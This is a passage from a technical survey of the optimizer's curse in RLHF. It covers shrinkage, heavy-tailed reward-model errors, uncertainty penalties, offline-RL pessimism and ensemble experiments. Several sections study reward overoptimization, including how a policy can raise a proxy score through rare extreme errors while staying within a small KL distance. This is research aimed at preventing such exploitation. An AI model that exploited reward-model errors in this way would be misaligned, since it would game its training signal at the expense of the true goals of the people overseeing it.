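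García Rasines describes a related distinction, due to Daniel Yekutieli, between two questions about students admitted to university on an exam mark. The ordinary posterior is correct for estimating each admitted student's ability from that student's mark, because each student brings a different ability. But an analyst who estimates the average ability at the students' school from the admitted students' marks alone must correct for the missing marks of those who weren't admitted. Forecasting the true reward of a best-of-N winner is like estimating one admitted student's ability, while estimating a reward model's average error from winners alone is like estimating the school's average.

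In a comment that the blog's editor posted under Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that selecting a quantity after looking at the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the prior. A prior chosen for convenience may then lead to conclusions that nobody should believe.

### The objection that nobody has a trustworthy prior

In *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay for people who compare charities, Christian Smith objects that the Bayesian correction works if the prior is right, but nobody knows the right prior for a question such as how much good a new charity will do. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also found it unclear what prior to use, and another worried that the correction might merely hide old mistakes.

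This objection is fair against any claim that Bayes' rule removes the bias in practice. It is a weaker argument for using raw scores, because taking a raw score as the forecast amounts to assuming an infinite τ², and an imperfect prior may well be closer to the truth than that assumption.

The normal model shows how much bias a wrong prior leaves. Suppose τ = σ = 1, but the analyst assumes a different τ. The remaining overstatement is the error in w times the winner's average score:

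| Assumed τ | w | Left at N = 10 | Left at N = 100 | Left at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (raw score) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | −1.06 | −1.38 |

Shrinkage still removes 40% of the bias if we assume twice the true spread, but if we assume half the true spread, the forecast is too low by 60% of the original bias. Both errors grow with N, so a prior that works for a small search may not work for a large one. Only the ratio of τ to σ affects w, so reporting half the true noise leaves the same bias as assuming twice the true spread. An error in the prior mean shifts the forecast by 1 − w times that error, regardless of N.

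The choice is often less sensitive to the prior than the forecast is. In the A and B example, A has the higher posterior mean for any τ below about 2.7. If τ is 1, A stays ahead unless the prior mean is above 1.67. Someone unsure of the prior can therefore be fairly confident about choosing A. If reasonable priors lead to different choices, getting a more accurate score for B would be more useful than arguing about which prior is right.

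You don't need a prior if you estimate the winner's value from data that wasn't used to choose it. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting corrected the forecast best when the treatments were similar, but no method was best in every case. Two reward models trained on separate halves of the human comparisons could still both be wrong about responses that neither half covered.

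### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal noise and a normal prior, a higher score always means a higher posterior mean. This can fail if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. 99% of the errors come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the other 1%, which we can call blunders, come from one with standard deviation 10. Nobody can tell in advance which responses have blunders.

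| Score | Probability of a blunder | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |

Up to a score of about 4.3, a higher score suggests a better response. Above that, the response is increasingly likely to be a blunder as the score rises. A response that scores 4 is therefore a better choice than one that scores 6, even though the same error distribution applies to both. With 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring one is nearly always a blunder and is worth less than 0.3 on average. Choosing the response with the highest posterior mean instead gets about 1.9.

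Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which the posterior returns to the prior as an observation grows. What matters is which has the heavier tail, the errors or the true values. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink only with the square of the distance, makes the difference easy to see. Take a score of 10, with a scale of 1 for both true rewards and errors:

- if both are normal, the posterior mean is 5,
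- if the true rewards are Cauchy and the errors normal, it is about 9.8,
- if the true rewards are normal and the errors Cauchy, it is about 0.2.

An extreme score is thus evidence of an extreme true reward or of an extreme error, whichever is more common. The analyst has to know which is more common among responses so unusual that there may be almost no data on them.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa applied the idea to optimization in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They model a score as the true value plus an independent error. As selection for high scores becomes stronger, the expected true value of the selected options falls back to that of ordinary options if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. They conclude that strong optimization is safe if the error is light-tailed.

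That conclusion depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value. Thomas and Kwa assumed independence to show that bad outcomes are possible even then. When the error and the true value are related, light tails don't protect against bad outcomes. In the earlier example where poor responses had noisier scores, a large enough search removed most of the gain even though all the errors were normally distributed.

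Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty fail. For example, suppose the reference model produces a score above S with probability 1/S³, so a score above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could produce such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average score would rise by at least 1,000, but its KL distance would be only about 0.03. If those scores are almost all error, the true reward hardly changes. With normal errors this doesn't work, because extreme scores are so rare that making them common enough to raise the average much requires a large KL distance.

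Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs to existing reward models and found the tails of the scores consistent with light-tailed error. This is some reassurance about the models they tested, but the search measured scores and could not observe the errors. Light-tailed scores imply light-tailed errors if the error is independent of the true reward, but not otherwise. For example, a response with an ordinary score of 3 could have a true reward of −1,000, and therefore an enormous error.

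## When does subtracting an uncertainty penalty remove the bias?

Shrinkage requires a prior, and a reward model doesn't supply one. A cheaper correction uses only the score r̂ and its reported uncertainty σ, and subtracts more from the less certain scores. Researchers use three main forms:

- the lower confidence bound, r̂ − kσ,
- the variance penalty, r̂ − λσ²,
- the ensemble minimum, which is the lowest of the scores that several reward models give the response.

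*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) gives the example of two restaurants, one averaging 5.0 stars over 5 reviews and the other 4.8 over 1,000. If single reviews have a standard deviation of 1, the averages have uncertainties of 0.45 and 0.03. Subtracting k times the uncertainty from each average then puts the second restaurant ahead for any k above 0.48.

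Unlike the multiplier k, λ has units, so a developer who multiplies all rewards by 10 can keep k but must divide λ by 10. The variance penalty is also smaller than the lower confidence bound's penalty for small uncertainties and larger for large ones. With k = λ = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.1 under the lower confidence bound and by 0.01 under the variance penalty. An uncertainty of 3 lowers it by 3 and 9, respectively.

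The minimum has no multiplier, so the number of reward models determines its strength. Suppose five models have independent, normal errors on a response, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their lowest score averages 1.16σ below their mean, and it exceeds the true reward only if all five models overrate the response, a 1 in 32 chance. But the minimum is noisier than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.67σ compared with 0.45σ. If σ is the same for every response, ranking by the minimum therefore amounts to ranking by the average with added noise, which makes the choice worse.

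From here on, σ is the standard deviation of the error in r̂ itself, and we assume that the reward model reports it correctly.

### One formula for the penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the variance penalty and the minimum from a single formula. They replace the score with a probability distribution p over the rewards that a response might truly have. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The response's pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

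minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting p = Q* · Z · exp(r/β) into the KL term gives

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

The KL distance on the right is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the pessimistic reward is

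−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula has three familiar cases:

- As β grows, changing p becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the formula approaches the mean of p.
- As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case. For an ensemble whose members count equally, that is the lowest score.
- If p is normal with mean r̂ and variance σ², the formula equals r̂ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

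The lower confidence bound isn't among these cases, but it follows if the adversary's KL divergence is capped at K instead of penalized. As in the earlier limit for policies, the adversary can then lower the mean of a normal distribution by at most σ√(2K), so k = √(2K).

The variance penalty is only an approximation when p isn't normal. For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

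| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At β = 1 the variance penalty is too small, because it doesn't reflect that the disagreement is all on the low side. At β = 0.2 the penalized score is far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, which can't estimate the finer shape of p. Even the variance is hard to estimate with five members, since the typical error is about 71% of its value.

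Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation in which the penalty changes sign. They treat the reference model as a prior over responses and suppose that a response counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over p gives an effective reward of

β log E[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal p is r̂ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty now raises the reward.

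A third answer is closer to Smith and Winkler's. If the goal is to maximize expected true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective is linear in r, so only the mean of p matters and σ drops out. All three derivations use the same evidence about a response but assume different attitudes to uncertainty, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify a variance penalty.

The recommended λ = 1/(2β) also depends on the choice to set two βs equal. One sets the penalty on the adversary, and the other sets the strength of the KL penalty in training. Hahami and colleagues make them equal for simplicity and say that they need not be. If they are equal, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 strengthens the optimizer and raises λ from 0.5 to 5.

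### How penalties differ from shrinkage

Shrinkage removes a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the score's distance from the prior mean, whereas a penalty removes an amount that depends only on σ. We can compare them using a score of 3, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and multipliers k = λ = 1.5, which make all three corrections equal at σ = 1.

| σ | Shrinkage removes | kσ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
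| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 6.00 | 24.00 |

Shrinkage subtracts at most 3 here, because when a score carries no information, the forecast is the prior mean. The penalties have no such limit, so they make a response with an uninformative score the worst possible choice, whereas shrinkage treats it as average.

If σ is the same for every response, the penalty is too, so it can correct the forecast but can't change which response is chosen. The multiplier k that corrects the forecast depends on the number of responses. With τ = σ = 1, the k that cancels the average overstatement is 1.09 for the best of 10 responses, 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Shrinkage halves the score in all three cases. A developer who sets k = 1.77 using samples of 100 and then draws 1,000 will overstate the winner's value by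 0.52 on average.

Even at the right N, the penalty removes the bias only on average over winners. With N = 100, a winning score of 3.0 implies an expected true reward of 1.5, but subtracting the penalty of 1.77 leaves 1.23, which is too low. For a winning score of 4.5, the expected true reward is 2.25 and the penalized score is 2.73, which is too high.

Another approach is to estimate the average overstatement for the specific problem instead of fixing k in advance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) does this for decisions fitted to data, such as the weights of an investment portfolio. Its correction approximates the average bias from the same data that produced the decision, so it doesn't need a held-out set. In an example with 40 assets and 100 observations, the correction was accurate enough to identify the best amount of caution for the portfolio. The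 uncorrected estimate made the portfolios look too good, and five-fold cross-validation made them look too bad. Iyengar and colleagues prefer this method to worst-case bounds, which they consider too conservative for any particular problem. However, it requires a mathematical description of how the decision depends on the data, which would be difficult to produce for a large language model.

With unequal noise, a penalty can change the choice, as shrinkage can. In the earlier example, response A scored 2.0 with noise 0.5 and response B scored 3.0 with noise 2, and shrinkage favoured A. The lower confidence bound agrees for any k above 0.67, and the variance penalty agrees for any λ above 0.27. Below the prior mean, they can disagree whatever the multiplier:

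| Response | Score | Noise | Posterior mean | Lower confidence bound, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Shrinkage ranks C above D because C's low score is mostly noise, and C may well be an ordinary response. Subtracting any uncertainty penalty ranks D above C, because D has both the higher score and the smaller uncertainty. This reversal matters little in a large best-of-N sample, where the winner almost always scores above the prior mean. It matters more when there are only a few responses to choose from.

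A large multiplier can also cause mistakes when scores are above the prior mean. A response that scores 3 with noise 1 has a posterior mean of 1.5, and one that scores 1 with noise 0.2 has a posterior mean of 0.96. With k = 3, their lower confidence bounds are 0 and 0.4, so ranking by the lower bound favors the response with the lower posterior mean.

### When a variance penalty equals shrinkage

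For one kind of prior, the variance penalty is exactly the Bayesian correction for high scores. Suppose that true rewards have an exponential upper tail, so that their density falls by a factor of e^λ with each extra unit of reward. The posterior density for a score V is then proportional to

exp(−λμ) · exp(−(V − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with mean V − λσ². The same λ works for every response, however noisy its score, provided that V − λσ² is far enough up the tail for the exponential shape to hold. In Efron's example, where the true values were exponential with mean 1, λ is 1, so a score of 5 with noise 1 becomes 4, as before.

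A normal prior falls off faster the further it is from its mean, so no single λ fits everywhere. Setting λσ² equal to the amount that shrinkage removes gives

λ = (V − m)/(τ² + σ²).

This is 1.6 for response A and 0.6 for response B. If the noise is small compared with τ and the leading responses have similar scores, λ is nearly the same for all of them, and a variance penalty is a good substitute for shrinkage. These conditions are least likely to hold for unusual responses, whose scores may be much noisier than those of other responses.

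The lower confidence bound, which subtracts kσ from each score, has no such case. By Tweedie's formula, the Bayesian correction for a smooth prior shrinks in proportion to σ² as the noise becomes small, while kσ shrinks only in proportion to σ. The lower confidence bound therefore subtracts too much from scores that are already accurate.

### Penalizing a posterior mean

A developer might apply shrinkage and then subtract a penalty to be safe. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is already correct on average after selection, so the penalty makes the forecast for the selected response too low by the amount subtracted. Response A has a posterior mean of 1.6 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.45, so a penalty with k = 1 lowers its forecast to 1.15.

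The extra penalty can also make the choice worse. Responses C and D have posterior means of −0.2 and −0.4 and posterior standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.45. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean puts D ahead, and choosing D lowers the expected reward by 0.2. This loss is consistent with the earlier result that no rule using the same scores does better on average than choosing the highest posterior mean. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves the same result for policies learned from logged data, including pessimistic ones.

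Someone who doesn't trust the prior, or who would be hurt more by a bad outcome than helped by a good one, may still want the penalty as a precaution, but not to correct for the optimizer's curse.

### Penalties in KL-penalized training

In KL-penalized training, the penalty σ²/(2β) has a precise effect, although it does only half of what one might hope.

The trained policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a weight proportional to exp(r̂/β). Take a large group of responses with the same true reward r and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. Their average weight is

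exp(r/β) · E[exp(e/β)] = exp(r/β) · exp(σ²/(2β²)).

If the developer could train on the true reward, each response in the group would have weight exp(r/β). Noise raises the group's average weight, and so makes the group more likely, even though the errors average zero. This is because the exponential raises the weight of overrated responses more than it lowers the weight of underrated ones. β times the logarithm of the group's average weight is r + σ²/(2β), which is Hahami and colleagues' optimistic formula. Ordinary training on noisy scores therefore favors responses with more uncertain scores by default.

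Subtracting σ²/(2β) from each score divides the group's weight by exp(σ²/(2β²)), which cancels the extra weight exactly. The policy then splits its probability between precise and noisy groups as if it had been trained on the true reward.

Within each group, however, the policy still favours responses with positive errors. As before, the raw score overstates the true reward by σ²/β on average, and the penalty removes only half of that. With β = 1, two groups with equal true rewards compare as follows:

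| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight without a penalty | 1.13 | 7.39 |
| Overstatement of the raw score | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Penalty σ²/(2β) | 0.125 | 2.00 |
| Overstatement of the penalized score | 0.125 | 2.00 |

Without the penalty, the noisy group gains about 6.5 times as much weight as the precise one. This ratio rises to about 1,800 when β = 0.5.

Doubling the penalty to σ²/β makes the forecast correct for both groups, but it multiplies their weights by 0.88 and 0.14, so the policy now underweights the noisy group. No multiple of σ² both corrects the forecast and restores the weights that the true reward would give. The calculation also assumes that each group contains many more than exp(σ²/(2β²)) responses, which is about 3,000 when σ = 2 and β = 0.5. In a smaller group, a few extreme errors determine the total weight, and the average is a poor estimate of it.

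Restoring those weights isn't necessarily the best use of a noisy score, either. If every response has the same σ, the uncertainty penalty is a constant, and the trained policy is the same with or without it. Shrinkage does change the policy, because multiplying every score by w has the same effect as raising β to β/w. With τ = σ = 1 and unshrunk scores, training raises the true reward by 1/β, but the KL penalty is also 1/β, so the net gain is zero. With shrunk scores, the true reward rises by 1/(2β) and the KL penalty is 1/(4β), so the net gain is 1/(4β). Half of the unshrunk policy's KL distance comes from fitting noise.

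### A guarantee that needs no prior

The case for penalties is stronger when nobody can supply a prior. Much of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of data. Optimizing a language model against a fixed reward model is a similar problem.

In the simplest version, the program chooses one option from a list. Write Γ(i) for a bound on the error of option i, and suppose that every error is within its bound at once:

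|V(i) − μ(i)| ≤ Γ(i) for every i.

The pessimistic rule chooses the option s with the highest V(i) − Γ(i). Since the bound holds for every option, it holds for s, and μ(s) is at least V(s) − Γ(s). The penalized score of the selected option therefore never overstates its true value. The regret has a limit too:

μ(b) − μ(s) ≤ μ(b) − [V(s) − Γ(s)] ≤ μ(b) − [V(b) − Γ(b)] ≤ 2Γ(b).

The first step uses the lower bound on μ(s). The second holds because s has the highest penalized score, so replacing s with the best option b cannot increase the amount in brackets. The third uses the bound on the error of b.

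For the greedy rule, which takes the highest V(i), the same assumption shows only that regret is at most Γ(b) + Γ(s). This limit is weaker because s, the option the rule selects, may have the widest bound of all. With pessimism, the limit depends only on how accurately the best option is known.

The proof still works if we replace b with any other option j in the second step, and the regret is then at most μ(b) − μ(j) + 2Γ(j). For example, if the best option is worth 10 with Γ = 5, and another is worth 9.5 with Γ = 0.2, the regret is at most 0.9. A pessimistic rule can do well without accurate data on the best option, as long as some option of nearly equal value is well measured.

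Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the result to sequences of decisions. The regret is at most twice the expected sum of the bounds along the best policy's path. They split the regret of any learned policy into parts. One part, which they call "spurious correlation", arises because the same data determine both the errors and the choice. With a single choice, this part is the overestimate of the selected option's value. Valid bounds stop it from adding to the regret, but no algorithm can remove all uncertainty about the best policy.

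Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example of what can happen without the penalty. One option always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.25 on average. Suppose the data contain a single trial of each inferior option. With ten such options, there is a 94% chance that at least one paid 1 in its trial, and the greedy rule then picks an inferior option. More trials of the best option don't help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's expected regret can stay near 0.3 in problems of this kind, even when over 90% of a large dataset concerns the best option. Under the pessimistic rule, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.

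### How large the multiplier must be

The guarantee requires every bound to hold at once, which is much harder than requiring each to hold 95% of the time. Set Γ = kσ and suppose the errors are normal. A given error exceeds kσ with a probability of at most exp(−k²/2), so the chance that any of N errors does so is at most N · exp(−k²/2). To keep this below δ, it is enough to choose

k = √(2 log(N/δ)).

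For large N this grows like √(2 log N). A much smaller k won't do when the errors are independent, because the largest of them is itself close to σ√(2 log N). The exact figures for independent errors, counting only overestimates, are:

| N | k needed for all bounds to hold 95% of the time | Chance that all hold with k = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 60% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.6% |
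| 1,000 | 3.88 | practically zero |

If the responses are equally good and equally noisy, the winner's own bound holds only when all the bounds do, as in the earlier example with three equal options. For N = 100, the table's 3.28 is well above the 1.77 that cancelled the average overstatement, because it has to prevent overstatement for every possible set of true rewards, and in 95% of samples instead of on average.

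The penalty grows slowly as options are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) for an option observed n times among A options, with noise of standard deviation 1. If the best option has 1,000 observations and δ is 0.05, the limit of twice the penalty is 0.27 with 100 options and 0.33 with 10,000.

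Language models can produce far more responses than that. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, for which the formula gives k = 47 at δ = 0.05. For best-of-N, we can count only the responses drawn if their errors are independent of the sampling. Reinforcement learning searches more widely and returns to the same errors repeatedly, so the right N is less clear.

One way to avoid counting responses is to use what their errors have in common. Cief and colleagues do this for ranked lists of search results. There are about 10³⁰ ways to rank 10 items from a catalogue of 1,000, so they compute bounds for the 1,000 items and derive a bound for every list from those. They compare item bounds from a Bayesian posterior, which are more practical when a prior is available, with bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which need no prior and apply to any quantity with a limited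 range.

Jin and colleagues do something similar for linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of d known features. The only errors are in the d weights, so the multiplier depends on d, not on the number of options. In the simplest case, with ordinary least squares and normal noise of known size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits every error to σ(y)√X, where X is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. For 100 features, X is below 124 in 95% of cases, so a multiplier of k = 11.2 covers every possible response at once. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

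A penalty of 11 standard deviations can outweigh most differences in score. As Hahami and colleagues note, developers usually tune the multiplier. A tuned value may well work better than k = 11.2, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that pessimism is close to the best possible rule in the worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove the same of greedy and optimistic rules. They study rules that pick the option with the highest V(i) + α/√n(i), where n(i) is the number of observations. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. Any rule with α in a suitable range is minimax optimal, meaning that its largest possible regret is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any rule can achieve.

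Both results are correct, but they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best option makes up at least a given share of the data. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations for each option and let any option be the best, including the one with the fewest observations. No rule can do well when the best option is almost unobserved, so their worst case doesn't distinguish good rules from poor ones.

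An example with two options makes the trade-off clear. The familiar option is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 observations. The unfamiliar one has a single observation with noise of standard deviation 1, and is worth either 0 or 1. With Chen and colleagues' penalty for δ = 0.05, which is 3.19 for the unfamiliar option, the expected regrets are:

| Rule | Unfamiliar option worth 0 | Unfamiliar option worth 1 |
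|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pessimistic | under 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Optimistic | 0.50 | under 0.001 |

The pessimistic rule almost always takes the familiar option and the optimistic rule the other. Xiao and colleagues use a mirrored pair of problems like this to show that no rule can be close to the best in every problem, because a rule that does very well in one must do far worse than some competitor in another.

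Choosing between the rows requires a belief about how often unfamiliar options are bad. If the probability that the unfamiliar option is worth 0 is q, pessimism has a lower expected regret than the greedy rule when q is above about 69%. Bayes' rule gives the best policy: take the unfamiliar option when its score exceeds

0.5 + log(q/(1 − q)).

This is a greedy comparison with a penalty of log(q/(1 − q)). The penalty is zero when q is 50%, 2.2 when q is 90%, and negative when unfamiliar options are more often good than bad. The pessimistic rule's penalty of 3.19 would be right if about 96% of unfamiliar options were bad, so a developer who uses it without a prior acts much like someone who believes that they are.

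Xiao and colleagues do find reasons to favour pessimism when there are many options. They suppose that a random subset of options has plenty of data and the rest have one observation each. Pessimism does well if the well-observed subset contains one good option, whereas the optimistic rule does well only if the data rule out every option worse than some good one. With 10 options, 5 of them well observed, pessimism has the smaller proven upper limit on regret in at least 99.6% of cases. A smaller limit doesn't guarantee smaller actual regret, so they also ran simulations. With two options, pessimism and optimism were each the best rule about half the time. As the number of options grew, the share of problems in which pessimism beat the other two rules approached 100%. If every option has the same number of observations, all three rules make the same choice.

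They also compare regret with how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when you already know which option is best. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. This is close to the 2Γ(b) guarantee that a pessimistic rule does well when the data determine the best option's value accurately.

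Whether that describes a given problem depends on where the data came from. Cief and colleagues argue that it often does in recommendation systems, because a company's existing system already shows mostly good items and so collects the most data on them. The same could hold for a reward model if people compared responses from a competent language model and most unfamiliar responses are worse. But pessimism penalizes unfamiliar responses whether they are worse or better. A sufficiently large k makes the rule choose whatever has the smallest uncertainty, almost regardless of its score. In the offline problem, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this amounts to copying the most frequent choice in the data, which works extremely well if the best option makes up more than half of the data and can fail completely if it doesn't.

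Even when the greedy rule makes the better choice, pessimism has the advantage that the selected option's true value will be at least its penalized score whenever the bounds hold. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use worst-case bounds in this way to evaluate and select policies as well as to train them. A company can then choose to replace its current policy only if the new one's lower bound is above the current policy's known value. The greedy rule's winning score can't provide this assurance because it is too high on average.

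## How much have uncertainty penalties helped in experiments?

The problem arose in recommender systems before it did in language models. A recommender system predicts how likely a visitor is to click on each product, and it learns this from the records of an earlier system that showed some products far more often than others. In *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation*, Jeunen and Goethals (2021) argued that showing the product with the highest predicted click rate causes the optimizer's curse. They proposed showing the product with the highest lower confidence bound on its click rate instead, and extended the work in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* (2022).

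Their reward model is a ridge regression. It predicts the reward as a weighted sum of features z and adds a cost for large weights during fitting. The fitted weights are also the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero, so the posterior variance of each prediction has an exact formula:

σ²(z) = zᵀH⁻¹z, where H = (sum of zzᵀ over the data)/s² + I/τ².

Here s is the noise in a single observation, τ is the prior standard deviation of each weight and I is the identity matrix. H measures the evidence in each direction of feature space, so σ is large when z points in a direction the data barely cover. Most of the methods in this section use some version of this formula.

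In the simplest case, each product has its own single feature. After n showings, the posterior mean is then clicks/(n + λ), with λ = s²/τ², and the posterior standard deviation is s/√(n + λ). Suppose one product got 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and another got 1 click in 4. With s = 0.22 and λ = 1, the predictions are 0.050 and 0.200, so the greedy rule shows the second product. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.036 and 0.003, so the penalized rule shows the first.

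In Jeunen and Goethals's simulations, the greedy rule obtained less reward than its model predicted for the recommendations it chose. The lower bound reduced this gap and increased the reward. It helped most when the old system had rarely varied its choices, when there was little data and when there were many products.

The earlier result that a penalty on a posterior mean can't improve the average choice requires the right prior, so it doesn't conflict with this gain. A lower bound can make up for a prior that shrinks predictions too little. In the example, λ = 1 corresponds to a prior in which click rates vary between products with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is far too much if most rates are near 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.02, λ would be about 120, the predictions would be 0.045 and 0.008, and the greedy rule would choose the first product without any penalty.

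### First tests on language models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a small version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters and their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward and labelled the training comparisons. They trained five reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which response is better.

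Under best-of-N, using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty almost eliminated the fall in true reward, with and without flipped labels, and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. Under PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, both methods reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces error, and disagreement among its models shows where error may remain. An improvement over a single reward model therefore doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

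In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used a Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The approximation treats the posterior over the model's weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens away from that centre. Doing this for every weight would be impractical, so they applied it only to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stayed fixed. The variance of a score has the same form as in ridge regression, except that z now holds the score's sensitivity to each adapter weight.

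The experiment again used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter stand-in for the true reward, with a reward model of only 70 million parameters. Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the true reward eventually fell as N grew. Penalizing the standard deviation or the variance considerably reduced this fall. The penalties also grew with N, so the Laplace approximation assigned more uncertainty to the responses that a larger search selects.

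The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better in smaller searches. That would make sense, since a small search mostly selects ordinary responses, whose scores are fairly accurate, and the standard-deviation penalty subtracts too much from accurate scores.

Yang and colleagues also combined the Laplace approximation with an ensemble. They assumed that the members' errors are independent and so partly cancel in the average. If the members make the same errors, averaging doesn't reduce them, and the combined estimate is too confident.

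Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of last-layer features, so the ridge formula applies to those features directly. The policy is trained to do well under the worst final-layer weights within a confidence region around the trained ones.

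The adversary has to use the same weights for every response. If z̄ is the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, the adversary can lower the policy's advantage over the reference by k√(z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄). This is never more than the average of separate penalties on the same feature differences. For example, if half of the responses differ from the reference by +1 in some uncertain direction and half by −1, separate penalties would lower every score. But any error in that weight raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, so it doesn't change the average. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, and reported better responses in evaluations that included human judgment. Their study is an exception to the usual practice of treating a second reward model as the true reward.

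### Using prediction error as a penalty

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block adapt a different kind of uncertainty estimate from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning. Those methods give a program a bonus for reaching situations it predicts poorly, and Yu, Wu and Block turn that bonus into a penalty.

The method has three steps:

1. Take the first ten layers of the reward model and freeze them. They convert each response into a list of numbers, which serves as the target.
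2. Train a second, smaller network to predict these numbers, using responses that the language model wrote to training questions. This requires no human labels.
3. For each new response, penalize the squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers.

A simplified case shows why the prediction error detects unfamiliar responses. Suppose both networks are linear and the training responses vary in only the first of two features. Training matches the predictor's weight on the first feature to the target's, but the data don't affect its weight on the second, which stays at its random starting value. The error on a new response then depends only on the size of its second feature.

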